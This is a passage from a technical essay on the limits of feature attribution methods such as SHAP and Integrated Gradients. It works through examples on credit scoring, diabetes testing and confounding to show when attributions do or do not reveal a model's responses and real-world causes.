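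The gradient does distinguish the banks, since it is +10 at A and −10 at B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can be used to determine whether an output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. Complete and linear methods still perform at chance however small the change, because the baseline stays fixed. How small the change must be for the gradient to be reliable depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient alone.

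### How often the sign is wrong

One objection is that the theorem is about the worst case. A rule counts as no better than guessing if it fails on a single pair of models, even if it works for nearly all others. A user may care more about how often the rule would mislead her.

Bilodeau and colleagues answer with models far too simple for the theorem to apply to, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ for a fixed $n \ge 2$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ the slope is $na - 1$, which is positive when $a > 1/n$. If the baseline has mean zero, as their proof assumes, the attribution is $a(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^n]) - 1$, which is positive only when $a > 1/(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^n])$. The signs disagree when $a$ lies between these two values. If $\mathbb{E}[X^n]$ is between ½ and 1, that interval includes everything from ½ to 2, so the attribution has the wrong sign for at least 28% of draws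 of $a$, but always for less than half. The model at the start of this section has $n = 2$ and a uniform baseline, so the interval runs from ½ to 1.5 and the attribution has the wrong sign for 24% of draws.

They also ran experiments in 2022 on small networks trained on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, *E. coli* proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained 20 test examples. To find the true direction of the response, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range either way, ran the network on 20 altered copies, and checked whether higher values gave a higher average output. They tested a rule that predicted a rise whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold, and tried 40 thresholds. They also tested whether a rule using only the size of the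 attribution could detect when the output was unusually sensitive to a feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Three local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over nearby points. They failed on other tabular datasets, and no method clearly beat chance on images.

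The results for direction are partly a product of the rule used to infer direction from attributions. On a perfectly linear model, the sign of a Shapley value agrees with the slope only for inputs above the average, so a rule that looks at the sign alone would fail on roughly half of all inputs. Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, perhaps because no input lies below the minimum, so the sign follows the average gradient. The experiments are good evidence against the common habit of reading a positive attribution as "more of this raises the output", but weaker evidence about what a more careful reader could learn from the same numbers.

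### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can test a specific change directly, without an attribution. If an applicant at bank A enters 4,000 and gets 70, that fully answers the question of what the model does with that change. Showing that no change within some range has an effect is harder, because there are infinitely many changes to try.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a bound for this case. They assume that the model is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that the output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any feature. The user picks $n$ random points at which $p$ features have each moved by up to $\delta$, and she reports an effect if the output rises above zero at any of them, where zero stands for no effect. She then raises no false alarms, and her probability of catching an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is

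$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}.$$

If the output reaches $\varepsilon$ at some point, the Lipschitz condition keeps it above zero within a distance of $\varepsilon / L$ on every side. This region is a small cube that fills a fraction $(2\varepsilon / L\delta)^p$ of the box of possible changes. The formula gives the chance that at least one of the $n$ points lands in the cube.

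The paper's example is a watermark of ten pixels on an X-ray. With $L = 1$, changes of up to 5% in each pixel and an effect of 1% in the output, the fraction is $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000. The paper gives roughly 20,000 as the number of evaluations needed for 90% sensitivity, and the formula gives about 22,000. A single pixel would need only five. The formula assumes that the whole cube fits inside the box. If the effect peaks exactly in a corner, only $1/2^{10}$ of the cube lies inside, and the number of evaluations rises to about 22 million. For a user who knows nothing about the model except $L$, the number of evaluations needed unavoidably grows exponentially with the number of features.

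These figures are for the worst-case models that the assumption allows, where the effect is one narrow spike. If the output rose with each of the ten pixels, the first query would show it. Computing attributions can also take many model evaluations. For the tables in their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues estimated SHAP values from 500 sampled subsets of features and 100 background examples, which is 50,000 evaluations per prediction if the software combines each subset with each example. The main limitation of querying is access, because a bank can query its own model but a refused applicant who has only a letter listing attributions can't.

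### Linear models and tame models

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their response to each feature is a straight line. It does apply to some other models without interactions, such as those of banks A and B, which have only one feature each. Recovering the response of such a model takes many attributions. For example, a plot of bank A's attributions for applicants at every income is its score curve shifted down by 60 points, and anyone can read the slope off the plot.

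A developer could choose a linear model to make its attributions easier to read, but those attributions would describe only that model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares logistic regression with boosted decision trees on data where education and experience reinforce each other. The trees learn the interaction and put their SHAP weight on the two features jointly. The regression can't represent the interaction, so it spreads weight over education, experience and whatever correlates with them. The two models can make the same predictions on held-out data and still respond differently when someone changes one input.

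A better objection is that training may produce models that are much less erratic than the theorem allows for. Limiting how steep a model can be is not enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Neither bank's score changes by more than 10 points per thousand euros anywhere, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that their result still holds under a Lipschitz condition, which sets this kind of limit.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, worked out what restrictions on the possible functions would make explanations informative. They begin with the class of functions the user considers possible. Learning the prediction rules out every function with a different output at that input, and learning the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the remaining functions form a less complex class than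 before. They measure complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a class can fit random labels.

By this standard, gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general. For example, the gradient at any one point on a straight line with tiny, steep ripples depends on the ripple there and gives no information about the line. Gradients become informative if the function's slopes and curvature are both limited. Marginal SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees, but not about decision trees in general. Guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input, instead of at one point, can also make it informative.

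An attribution can tell users more when the model is simple or robust, provided they know that it is. Günther and colleagues conclude that developers would have to disclose how simple or robust their models are, and they doubt that current methods could otherwise satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns the right to an explanation. Their standard for an informative explanation is also low. An explanation can rule out enough functions to meet it and still leave some that rise with the feature and others that fall, in which case the user still doesn't know whether to increase or decrease the feature.

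Whether ordinary training makes large networks regular enough for attributions to predict their responses to change is an empirical question. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values with measured effects inside a language model. The features are internal ones extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as many features, few of them active at a time. The ranking by attribution disagreed with the ranking by measured effect. When the edit inserted a sentiment signal, attributions identified the relevant features fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the edit deleted one, they scored 0.52 and 0.51. Attributions computed for the individual input predicted the direction of an effect better than global ones did. They also predicted its importance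 better, but that advantage disappeared once the comparison took account of how active each feature was. The test covered one model, one layer and one task, so it shows that the problem can occur in a trained network, but not how common it is.

### What a zero means

The cancer researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a trial criterion had no effect, but the usual condition on attributions supports only the reverse inference. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) states that if a feature has no impact on the model's output, its attribution should be zero for every input. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy this condition, while conditional Shapley values can violate it, as the example of the two identical features showed. With all three methods, a feature can have an attribution of zero and still affect the output. Income, for example, has an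 attribution of zero at banks A and B, although it is the only thing that affects their scores.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort out what people can mean when they call a feature irrelevant. For the model as a function they distinguish three meanings:

- Globally null: the output does not depend on the feature for any input.
- Locally null at an input: the output does not depend on the feature anywhere in some neighbourhood of that input.
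- Pointwise null at an input: the slope with respect to the feature is zero there.

For smooth functions, a globally null feature is locally null everywhere, and a locally null feature is pointwise null. The reverse implications fail. The function $x^2$ is pointwise null at $x = 0$, where its slope is zero, but not locally null, because any move away from 0 raises the output. The function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat is locally null at $x = 2$ but not globally null, and Integrated Gradients gives the feature an attribution of 1 there. Bank A's slope at the applicant's income is 10, so an attribution of zero does not establish even that a feature is pointwise null, the weakest of the three properties.

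Other meanings concern the data or the world. A feature can be statistically null (independent of the outcome), null for prediction (the best achievable error is no worse without it) or causally null (intervening on it would not change the outcome). A feature can easily be null in one sense but not another. A model that uses $x_1$ and ignores its exact copy $x_2$ depends only on $x_1$, yet $x_1$ is null for prediction because a new model could use the copy. Deleting the sex field from a model makes sex globally null for the function, but if the remaining features reveal sex, the deletion does not bring about demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of sex. Raskutti and colleagues therefore separate the kind of irrelevance that a method is meant to detect from the kind that a zero from that method establishes.

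Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a whole dataset and discard features with a small average. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that discarding a feature can be unsafe even when its SHAP value is exactly zero at every data point. Their counterexample has data on a ring, and a ring of four points is enough to show why. Suppose two features each take the values 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the model's output for each combination. Only the four combinations in bold occur in the data, and they occur equally often.

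| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 3 | **−1** | 3 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| $x_1 = 2$ | −3 | **1** | −3 |

When $x_2$ is 1, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from −1 to 1, so the model depends on $x_1$ within the data. Now compute the marginal Shapley value of $x_1$ at the point (2, 1). With nothing known the average output is 0. With only $x_1$ known it is $\tfrac14(-3) + \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac14(-3) = -1$, with only $x_2$ known it is 0, and with both known it is 1. The value is

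$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(-1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0,$$

and it is also zero at the other three points. The outputs of −3 and 3, which no real case ever produces, cancel the effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that if a feature's marginal Shapley value is zero at every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations that never occur together, then the output does not depend on that feature at any of those combinations. In the table, $x_1$ gets −2 at the impossible point (2, 0), which reveals the dependence. To check this in practice, one can shuffle each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the values.

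The guarantee is looser when the average is small but not zero. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and a feature's average absolute attribution on shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function that ignores that feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\varepsilon$. With ten features and an average of 0.001, the bound is 0.1, which allows a typical error of about 0.3 on outputs between 0 and 1. The error is also averaged over shuffled data, and realistic cases may be a small part of that data.

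### Necessity and sufficiency

"How important was income?" has no single answer, but two narrower questions do. Would the decision have been different if only the income had been different? And would this income have led to the same decision whatever the other features were? Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, turn these questions into two scores for a feature value $x_j = a$ and a decision $y^*$:

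$$\alpha = \Pr(x_j = a \text{ is a cause of } y^* \mid x_j = a,\; y = y^*), \qquad \beta = \Pr(y = y^* \mid x_j \leftarrow a).$$

The arrow means someone sets the feature to $a$ while the others vary. In the simplest version, a value is a cause if changing it alone would change the decision. The score $\alpha$ measures necessity, and $\beta$ measures sufficiency.

They illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 when $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \ge 0.5$, for features that are 0 or 1. Whenever the output is 1, switching off $x_1$ changes it, so $x_1 = 1$ has $\alpha = 1$. With $x_1$ on, the output is 1 in three of the four combinations of $x_2$ and $x_3$, so $\beta = ¾$. For $x_2 = 1$, both scores are ½. At the input (1, 1, 1), switching off $x_2$ alone doesn't change the output. But its Shapley value there, with all zeros as the baseline, is ⅙, because switching it off would change the output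 if $x_3$ were 0.

The refused applicant from the earlier sections, with an income of 2,000 and repayments of 300, scored 40 where the bank required 55. An income of 5,000, the only other income among the bank's customers, would raise her score to 79. Repayments of 150 or zero would raise it to 55 or 70 respectively. Both of her values were therefore necessary for the refusal, given these alternatives, but neither was sufficient. The bank would refuse one in nine applicants with her income and a random customer's repayments, and one in three with her repayments and a random customer's income. Her repayments are therefore closer to being sufficient, although income ranks first by marginal Shapley value. These results depend on which changes are considered. If her income could rise by only 500 euros, she would score 46.5 and the bank would still refuse her.

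Mothilal and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on three datasets about income and credit by searching for altered inputs that reversed the model's decision. They first let only a chosen feature change, to test whether it was necessary, and then let everything except that feature change, to test whether it was sufficient. The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither. On two of the datasets, changing features outside the top three produced more reversals than changing any of the top three, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets many features against a few. The methods also ranked features differently. For a model of hospital admissions with more than 200 features, SHAP ranked demographic features first, LIME ranked the patients' chief complaints first, and a method based on counterfactual examples ranked triage measurements first.

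Scores of this kind can also distinguish a feature the model ignores from one it uses but that gets zero attribution for a particular input and baseline. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 when $x_1 - x_2 > 1$ and ignores $x_3$. With baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1), no mixture of the two makes the difference exceed 1, so the output never changes and $x_1$ and $x_3$ both get zero. The paper's method, FANS, also uses other inputs near the original. It takes cases where perturbing a feature changed the prediction and checks whether perturbing the other features instead would have left the prediction unchanged. It also takes cases where perturbing the other features changed nothing and checks whether perturbing this feature would have changed the prediction. The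 combined score is always zero for $x_3$ and can be positive for $x_1$. However, FANS chooses the neighbourhood and the threshold for a "change" to maximise the score, so a high score means that the feature matters somewhere near the input, but not necessarily at it.

For simplicity, Mothilal and colleagues assume in these definitions that any feature can change independently of the others. This is true of the entries on an application form but not of the applicant's finances.

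## Whether an attribution shows what causes the outcome in the world

Suppose a user knows exactly how a model responds to every change in its inputs. Suppose the model also predicts as well as any model could, so that $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, where $Y$ now stands for the outcome in the world rather than the model's output. The user still doesn't know what causes $Y$, because training rewards a model for using any variable that helps predict the outcome, whether or not that variable influences it.

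### Common causes, mediators and consequences

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, recall the textbook case of ice cream and drownings. To put numbers on it, suppose half the days at a beach are hot. Ice cream sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool ones. Someone drowns on 9% of hot days and 1% of cool ones, whatever the sales. A model that sees only the sales figures should predict 7.4% for a day with high sales and 2.6% for a day with low sales, against an average of 5%. Because sales are the only feature, completeness gives high sales the whole difference from the average, an attribution of +2.4 percentage points. The attribution is right about the model, and sales do help to predict drownings. But closing the ice cream stand would leave the average risk at 5%, because heat is a common cause of sales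 and drownings.

If the data also include temperature, the best model ignores sales, and their marginal Shapley value drops to zero. Their conditional Shapley value on a hot day with high sales is still +1.2 points.

A mediator can produce the opposite error, in which a real cause receives an attribution of zero. At the bank from the earlier sections, income affects repayments through $D := 3 - 0.5\,I + U$. Suppose the chance of default, in percent, is $5 + 10D$, so income affects the risk only through debt. The best model then uses only the debt field. For the applicant who earns 2,000 euros and repays 300, it predicts a risk of 35%, against an average of 15%. The marginal Shapley values are +20 points for debt and 0 for income. Yet an extra 1,000 euros of income would lower her repayments by 50 euros and her risk by 5 points.

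Income's attribution of zero also depends on which variables the bank records. If it recorded $U$ instead of debt, the same risk would be $35 - 5I + 10U$, and the applicant's attributions would be +10 for income and +10 for $U$. A feature that has no role in a prediction gains one when someone rewrites another input in terms of it. Zhao (2024) makes the same point with random signs in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”*.

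A mediator can also make a feature's total effect opposite in sign to its direct effect. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) studied house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres. But in a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), moving an area farther out while keeping its other features fixed lowered the predicted price, mainly very close to the centres. They suggest that the overall rise in prices with distance is indirect, for example because crime is higher in the city. Both signs can be right, since one describes the total effect of distance and the other its direct effect.

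Sometimes the mediator is missing from the data. Zhao and Hastie retell the case of a model that learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where better treatment kept them alive. An attribution that counts asthma as protective describes this model correctly. But if a hospital sent asthmatics home because of their low scores, they would lose the care that had produced those scores.

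A feature can also be a consequence of the outcome. Zhao and Hastie imagine a teacher who estimates how long students studied from their grades. Say that study time is normally distributed with a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 2, and that

$$\text{grade} := 50 + 5 \times \text{hours} + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is also normal and has a standard deviation of 10. The best prediction of study time is then $4 + 0.1 \times (\text{grade} - 70)$. A student with a grade of 90 gets a prediction of 6 hours, and the grade gets an attribution of +2. Adding ten points to her grade would raise the prediction by an hour, but she would have studied no longer. Models that diagnose a disease from its symptoms have the same structure.

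### Breakfast and diabetes

Ice cream sales and grades are at least correlated with what they predict. A collider can bring in a feature that has no connection with the outcome at all. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who ignores a doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

$$G := 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the breakfast's carbohydrates in grams, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Of all patients, 15% have diabetes. Carbohydrates average 60 g with a standard deviation of 25 g, and they are independent of diabetes. Glucose is a common effect of breakfast and diabetes, and hence a collider.

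Take a patient with a glucose reading of 133 who ate 60 g of carbohydrates. Without diabetes her expected reading is $85 + 24 = 109$, and with diabetes it is 149. The actual reading is 24 above the one and 16 below the other, which favours diabetes by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{24^2 - 16^2}{2 \times 10^2}\right) = e^{1.6} \approx 5.$$

Before the test, the odds of diabetes were 15 to 85. Multiplying them by this factor gives odds of about 0.87 to 1, or a probability of 0.47.

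Another patient has the same reading but ate 110 g. His expected readings are 129 without diabetes and 169 with it. A reading of 133 is now almost exactly what breakfast alone would produce. The factor is $e^{-6.4}$, about 0.0017, and the probability of diabetes falls to 0.0003. In general,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid G, C) \approx \sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109.3)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

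Martin and Haufe use the conditional version of Shapley values. When only breakfast is known, the probability of diabetes stays at 0.15. When only the glucose reading of 133 is known, it is 0.282. For the patient who ate 110 g, breakfast therefore receives

$$\phi_C = \tfrac12(0.15 - 0.15) + \tfrac12(0.0003 - 0.282) = -0.141.$$

| Carbohydrates | Probability of diabetes at glucose 133 | Attribution to breakfast | Attribution to glucose |
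|---|---|---|---|
| 60 g | 0.466 | +0.092 | +0.224 |
| 110 g | 0.0003 | −0.141 | −0.009 |

Someone who reads these numbers as causal effects would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. The marginal version would make this error worse, because the large breakfast's attribution would be roughly −0.29.

With glucose fixed, a larger breakfast is evidence against diabetes, so the model is correct to give a lower output when a larger breakfast is entered on the form. But serving the patient a larger breakfast doesn't lower the output, because it also raises her glucose. Another 50 g would raise the first patient's glucose to 153, and since the formula depends only on $G - 0.4C$, the model would still give her a probability of 0.47.

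Statisticians call a feature like breakfast a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature. Martin and Haufe note that definitions in the literature partly contradict one another, and they use the term for any feature connected to the outcome by a path that contains a collider. Even in a simple linear model, the weights make suppressors look relevant.

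Without the breakfast data, the model would give both patients a probability of 0.28, so a hospital that wants accurate diagnoses should keep asking about breakfast. But a researcher looking for the causes of diabetes should ignore the attribution to breakfast.

### Setting the other features instead of observing them

An easy way to avoid suppressors is to relate each feature to the outcome by itself. Breakfast alone doesn't predict diabetes, so it would get zero. This approach misses features that matter only in combination. Let two fair coins determine an outcome that occurs when exactly one of them shows heads. Neither coin predicts anything alone, but together they determine the outcome. (Martin and Haufe illustrate the point with the product of two coins coded 0 and 1, which doesn't work, because a 1 on either coin raises the chance of a product of 1 from ¼ to ½.)

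Their own method keeps the combinations but treats the feature under study differently from the others, which they call its context. It observes the feature and intervenes on the context:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

Causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values, average these differences over all sets $S$ of other features with the usual Shapley weights. When the method evaluates breakfast, glucose is the context. If someone forces a patient's glucose to 133, the reading no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast, so knowing about the breakfast gives no information about the disease. Breakfast gets zero for every patient. Glucose keeps its earlier values of +0.224 and −0.009 because nothing causes breakfast in this example, so setting breakfast gives the same result as observing it.

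Martin and Haufe prove that a feature's cc-Shapley value is zero whenever the causal graph implies that the feature is independent of the outcome. But the method gives up completeness, so the values need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. For the patient who ate 110 g, they add up to −0.009, while the difference is −0.150.

The repair also removes only the association that colliders create. Glucose gets a large value for the first patient, although raising someone's glucose reading doesn't give them diabetes. Martin and Haufe intend this, because a method that gave nonzero values only to causes of the outcome would give every feature in this example zero. They want to find features that stay informative under interventions on the other features. Associations due to common causes also remain. On the hot day with high ice cream sales and a recorded temperature,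 sales still have a cc-Shapley value of +1.2 points, all from the term with no context.

A test of the idea used 3,000 randomly generated linear causal models with eight features each. It compared one feature's coefficient in three regressions: with that feature alone, with a second feature observed, and with the second feature set by intervention. When the second feature acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its value in the first regression, while setting it did not change the coefficient. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, so the test needed no prior causal knowledge. The algorithm could do this because the relations were linear and the noise was not Gaussian.

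In another simulation, body mass index raises the risk of diabetes by design, from 12% at an index of 25 to 27% at 35. Two blood sugar measurements depend on both the index and the disease. Ordinary Shapley values gave a high index a negative attribution, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that it lowers the risk. The cc-Shapley values gave it a positive attribution.

Martin and Haufe's real data are measurements of signalling proteins in cells, for which biologists have published a causal graph. They predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from seven others. Considered alone, a high level of the protein PKC was associated with slightly more PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This is weaker evidence than the simulations provide, partly because an error in the published graph would affect the result.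 Martin and Haufe fitted a causal model to that graph and calculated both sets of values on data the model generated. They also had no independent measure of each protein's importance, so they judged the values by how well they agreed with the proteins' individual associations with PKA. When colliders are present, cc-Shapley values tend towards such agreement by construction.

The method needs two fitted models and the causal graph for each feature and each context. It also assumes that no hidden variable affects several of the recorded ones and that each variable has a fixed meaning, which a pixel in a photograph lacks. Other researchers have built causal knowledge into Shapley values differently, but in the breakfast example, several of their methods either still give breakfast a nonzero attribution or give glucose an attribution of zero.

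### When the model's response equals a causal effect

Under some conditions, an ordinary predictive model does reveal causal effects. In 2001 the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot, which shows a model's average output as one feature changes while the others keep the values they have in the data. This average is the marginal expectation with one known feature. Zhao and Hastie noticed that it has the same formula as the adjustment that corrected the comparison of the expensive and the cheap treatment, with the remaining features in the place of illness. If the model is close to $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, its average response to an input intervention therefore matches the result of the world intervention, provided that the remaining features meet Pearl's back-door criterion. For a feature $X_j$, the criterion has two parts:

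- None of the remaining features is an effect of $X_j$, direct or indirect.
- The remaining features block every back-door path, which is any path between $X_j$ and $Y$ that begins with an arrow into $X_j$.

Including a confounder in the model blocks a path that runs through it. A collider blocks a path as long as the model includes neither the collider nor any of its effects. The data must also cover the relevant combinations of values, or the model has to extrapolate.

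Ice cream sales fail these tests unless someone records the temperature, because the back-door path through the heat stays open. Income fails because it affects debt, and breakfast fails because it affects glucose. A grade fails because study time, the outcome, directly causes it, and no other feature can block that path. Debt passes because the only cause it shares with default is income, which the bank records. The results for debt and income also explain why the marginal version gave the right average score for a change in customers' debts but the wrong one for a change in their incomes.

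Zhao notes that the assumption of no hidden confounding holds automatically for a model's own output but needs an argument when the question is about the world. The word "causal" in a method's name may refer only to the model. For example, *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) uses "causal attribution" to mean the effect of a model's inputs on its output.

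The back-door result applies to an average response curve. A marginal Shapley value combines responses for many sets of features, so extending the result to it would require the back-door criterion to hold for all of those sets. No feature could then affect any other. Even then, the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues would apply, and the sign of the Shapley value would not reliably show which way to change the feature.

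When some of the model's other features are effects of $X_j$, the model may still show the controlled direct effect of $X_j$, which is the effect of changing $X_j$ while holding those features fixed. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023) shows that any type of predictive model can estimate this effect if the data include all direct causes of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects. A user needs to know that both conditions hold, but doesn't need the complete causal graph.

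Cheng and colleagues use similar conditions to determine which features are direct causes of the outcome. For binary features, they switch a feature from 0 to 1 in every case and average the change in the model's output. They assume that the model reproduces the true probabilities, that the data contain no variables affected by the outcome, that all relevant variables are observed, and that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph. Their theorem states that, under these assumptions, the average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause.

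An accurate model doesn't respond to a feature that isn't a direct cause, because that feature adds no information once the direct causes are known. But even when all the assumptions hold, the average response to a direct cause can also be zero, because positive and negative responses can cancel. Suppose an outcome occurs when exactly one of two features is present, and the second is present in half of all cases. Switching on the first feature raises the output by 1 in half the cases and lowers it by 1 in the rest, so the average is zero. Looking at the individual responses as well as their average would reveal the cause.

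Hidden variables are a more serious problem. In a variation of the breakfast example, the outcome is a complication next year, caused by undiagnosed diabetes. Breakfast and glucose both come before the complication, so the data contain no consequences of the outcome. An accurate model still adjusts for breakfast when it uses the glucose reading, so breakfast again looks protective. Cheng and colleagues identify this pattern and propose a test that discards any feature that is independent of the outcome when considered alone. The test would discard breakfast, but it can miss other features that hidden variables falsely make look like causes.

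In the paper's simulations with every variable observed, the features with a non-zero average attribution matched the direct causes almost perfectly. With six hidden direct causes that had no recorded cause or effect, agreement fell to about 70%, and the models' accuracy fell to between 63% and 68%. The agreement figures need some caution because the paper's formula for agreement can't give a value below 100%, so it must contain a mistake. If the intended measure was the share of true causes recovered, it doesn't count features wrongly identified as causes.

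A model can be accurate without relying only on direct causes. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated insurance data to predict the cost of a damaged car. The direct causes were the damage, the car's value and theft. Both models were 98.6% accurate. The logistic regression's six largest average responses were all to direct causes, but two of the random forest's five largest were to accident severity, which affects the cost only through the damage.

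### How often applied work can claim this

The conditions are plausible in some settings. Cheng and colleagues suggest gene activity and the proteins it produces, where biologists know which comes first even if they don't know how the genes affect one another. Another setting is when people assign labels by looking at the inputs, as when they sort photographs. The features then do cause the label, although the model explains only how people label pictures.

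Elsewhere, researchers have to argue for the conditions case by case. Zhao and Hastie do so for air pollution in the Boston housing data. They assume that pollution affects none of the other recorded features and that those features block every back-door path. Under these assumptions, pollution has little effect on house prices until it reaches a high level, where prices drop sharply. They say these assumptions are their own judgement and leave open whether the drop reflects leftover confounding. With data on 398 cars, three types of accurate model gave conflicting results on whether slower acceleration goes with better or worse fuel economy when the other features are held fixed.

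No survey has counted how many applied studies meet the conditions, but one review estimated how many draw conclusions about the world. For *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), Ragodos, Wang and colleagues collected 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data and not just the model, and that another 15% were ambiguous. Typical claims were that a feature had a positive impact on the outcome, or that policymakers should increase it. About three quarters of the 42% had appeared in leading journals. The sample covers one field, and the count depends on how Ragodos and colleagues interpreted each paper's wording.

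One study tested whether attributions recover the relationships in the data, which is an easier standard than whether they identify causes. In a simulated loan dataset, approval followed a known linear rule, and a neural network learned to predict it with 86% accuracy. For one approved applicant, SHAP gave being married a negative value, although marriage raised his score under the rule. It also ranked his clean payment record first, although credit score had the largest weight in the rule. The ranking may reflect how far he was from the average applicant on each feature. The negative value is harder to explain this way, and suggests that the network had learned the wrong response to marriage or that the software had estimated the SHAP value poorly.

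Ragodos and colleagues note that even a correct description of these relationships would not have been causal without further assumptions. Zhao and Hastie write that people who collect data for prediction usually neglect the back-door conditions, which take considerable knowledge of the subject to check. Such datasets tend to contain whatever was easy to record and improved accuracy, including consequences of the outcome. Both papers recommend using explanations to suggest causal hypotheses and then testing them with separate studies, such as randomised experiments.

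## Attribution methods that are given a causal model

A user who knows, or is willing to assume, how the features affect one another can build this into the attributions. The cc-Shapley values in the breakfast example do so but do not satisfy completeness. Two other methods keep completeness: causal Shapley values change the value function in Shapley's formula, and asymmetric Shapley values change the set of feature orders.

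### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value function as the average prediction after a world intervention on the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

Janzing and colleagues intervened only on the model's inputs, which gave the marginal expectation. In the causal version, intervening on the known features also changes any missing features that are their effects.

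Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2019. According to Heskes and colleagues, these use the conditional expectation but average only over feature orderings in which causes come before their effects.

A model with two features is enough to compare the methods. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, so the model ignores its first feature. In the world, let $X_2 := X_1 + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the average output is 0. Under every version the output is 1 once $x_2$ is known. The versions differ only in $v(\{1\})$, the output when only $x_1$ is known, and with both orders allowed

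$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - 0\bigr] + \tfrac12[1 - 1] = \tfrac12\, v(\{1\}).$$

The marginal expectation of $X_2$ is 0 whatever $x_1$ is, so the marginal version gives (0, 1). Setting $X_1$ to 1 in the world raises the mean of $X_2$ to 1, so the causal version gives (½, ½). The asymmetric version allows only the order in which $x_1$ comes first, so $x_1$ receives the whole change from 0 to 1, giving (1, 0).

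Now suppose the arrow is reversed, so that $X_2$ has variance 2 and $X_1 := \tfrac12 X_2 + \varepsilon'$, where the noise $\varepsilon'$ is normal with variance ½. The pairs $(X_1, X_2)$ have exactly the same distribution as before, so we could not tell the two cases apart however many pairs we observed. But setting $X_1$ no longer changes $X_2$, so the causal version gives (0, 1). The features could also be correlated because of a hidden common cause, or because each affects the other.

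| Causal structure | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 \to X_2$ | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (1, 0) |
| $X_2 \to X_1$ | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| hidden common cause | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| each affects the other | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

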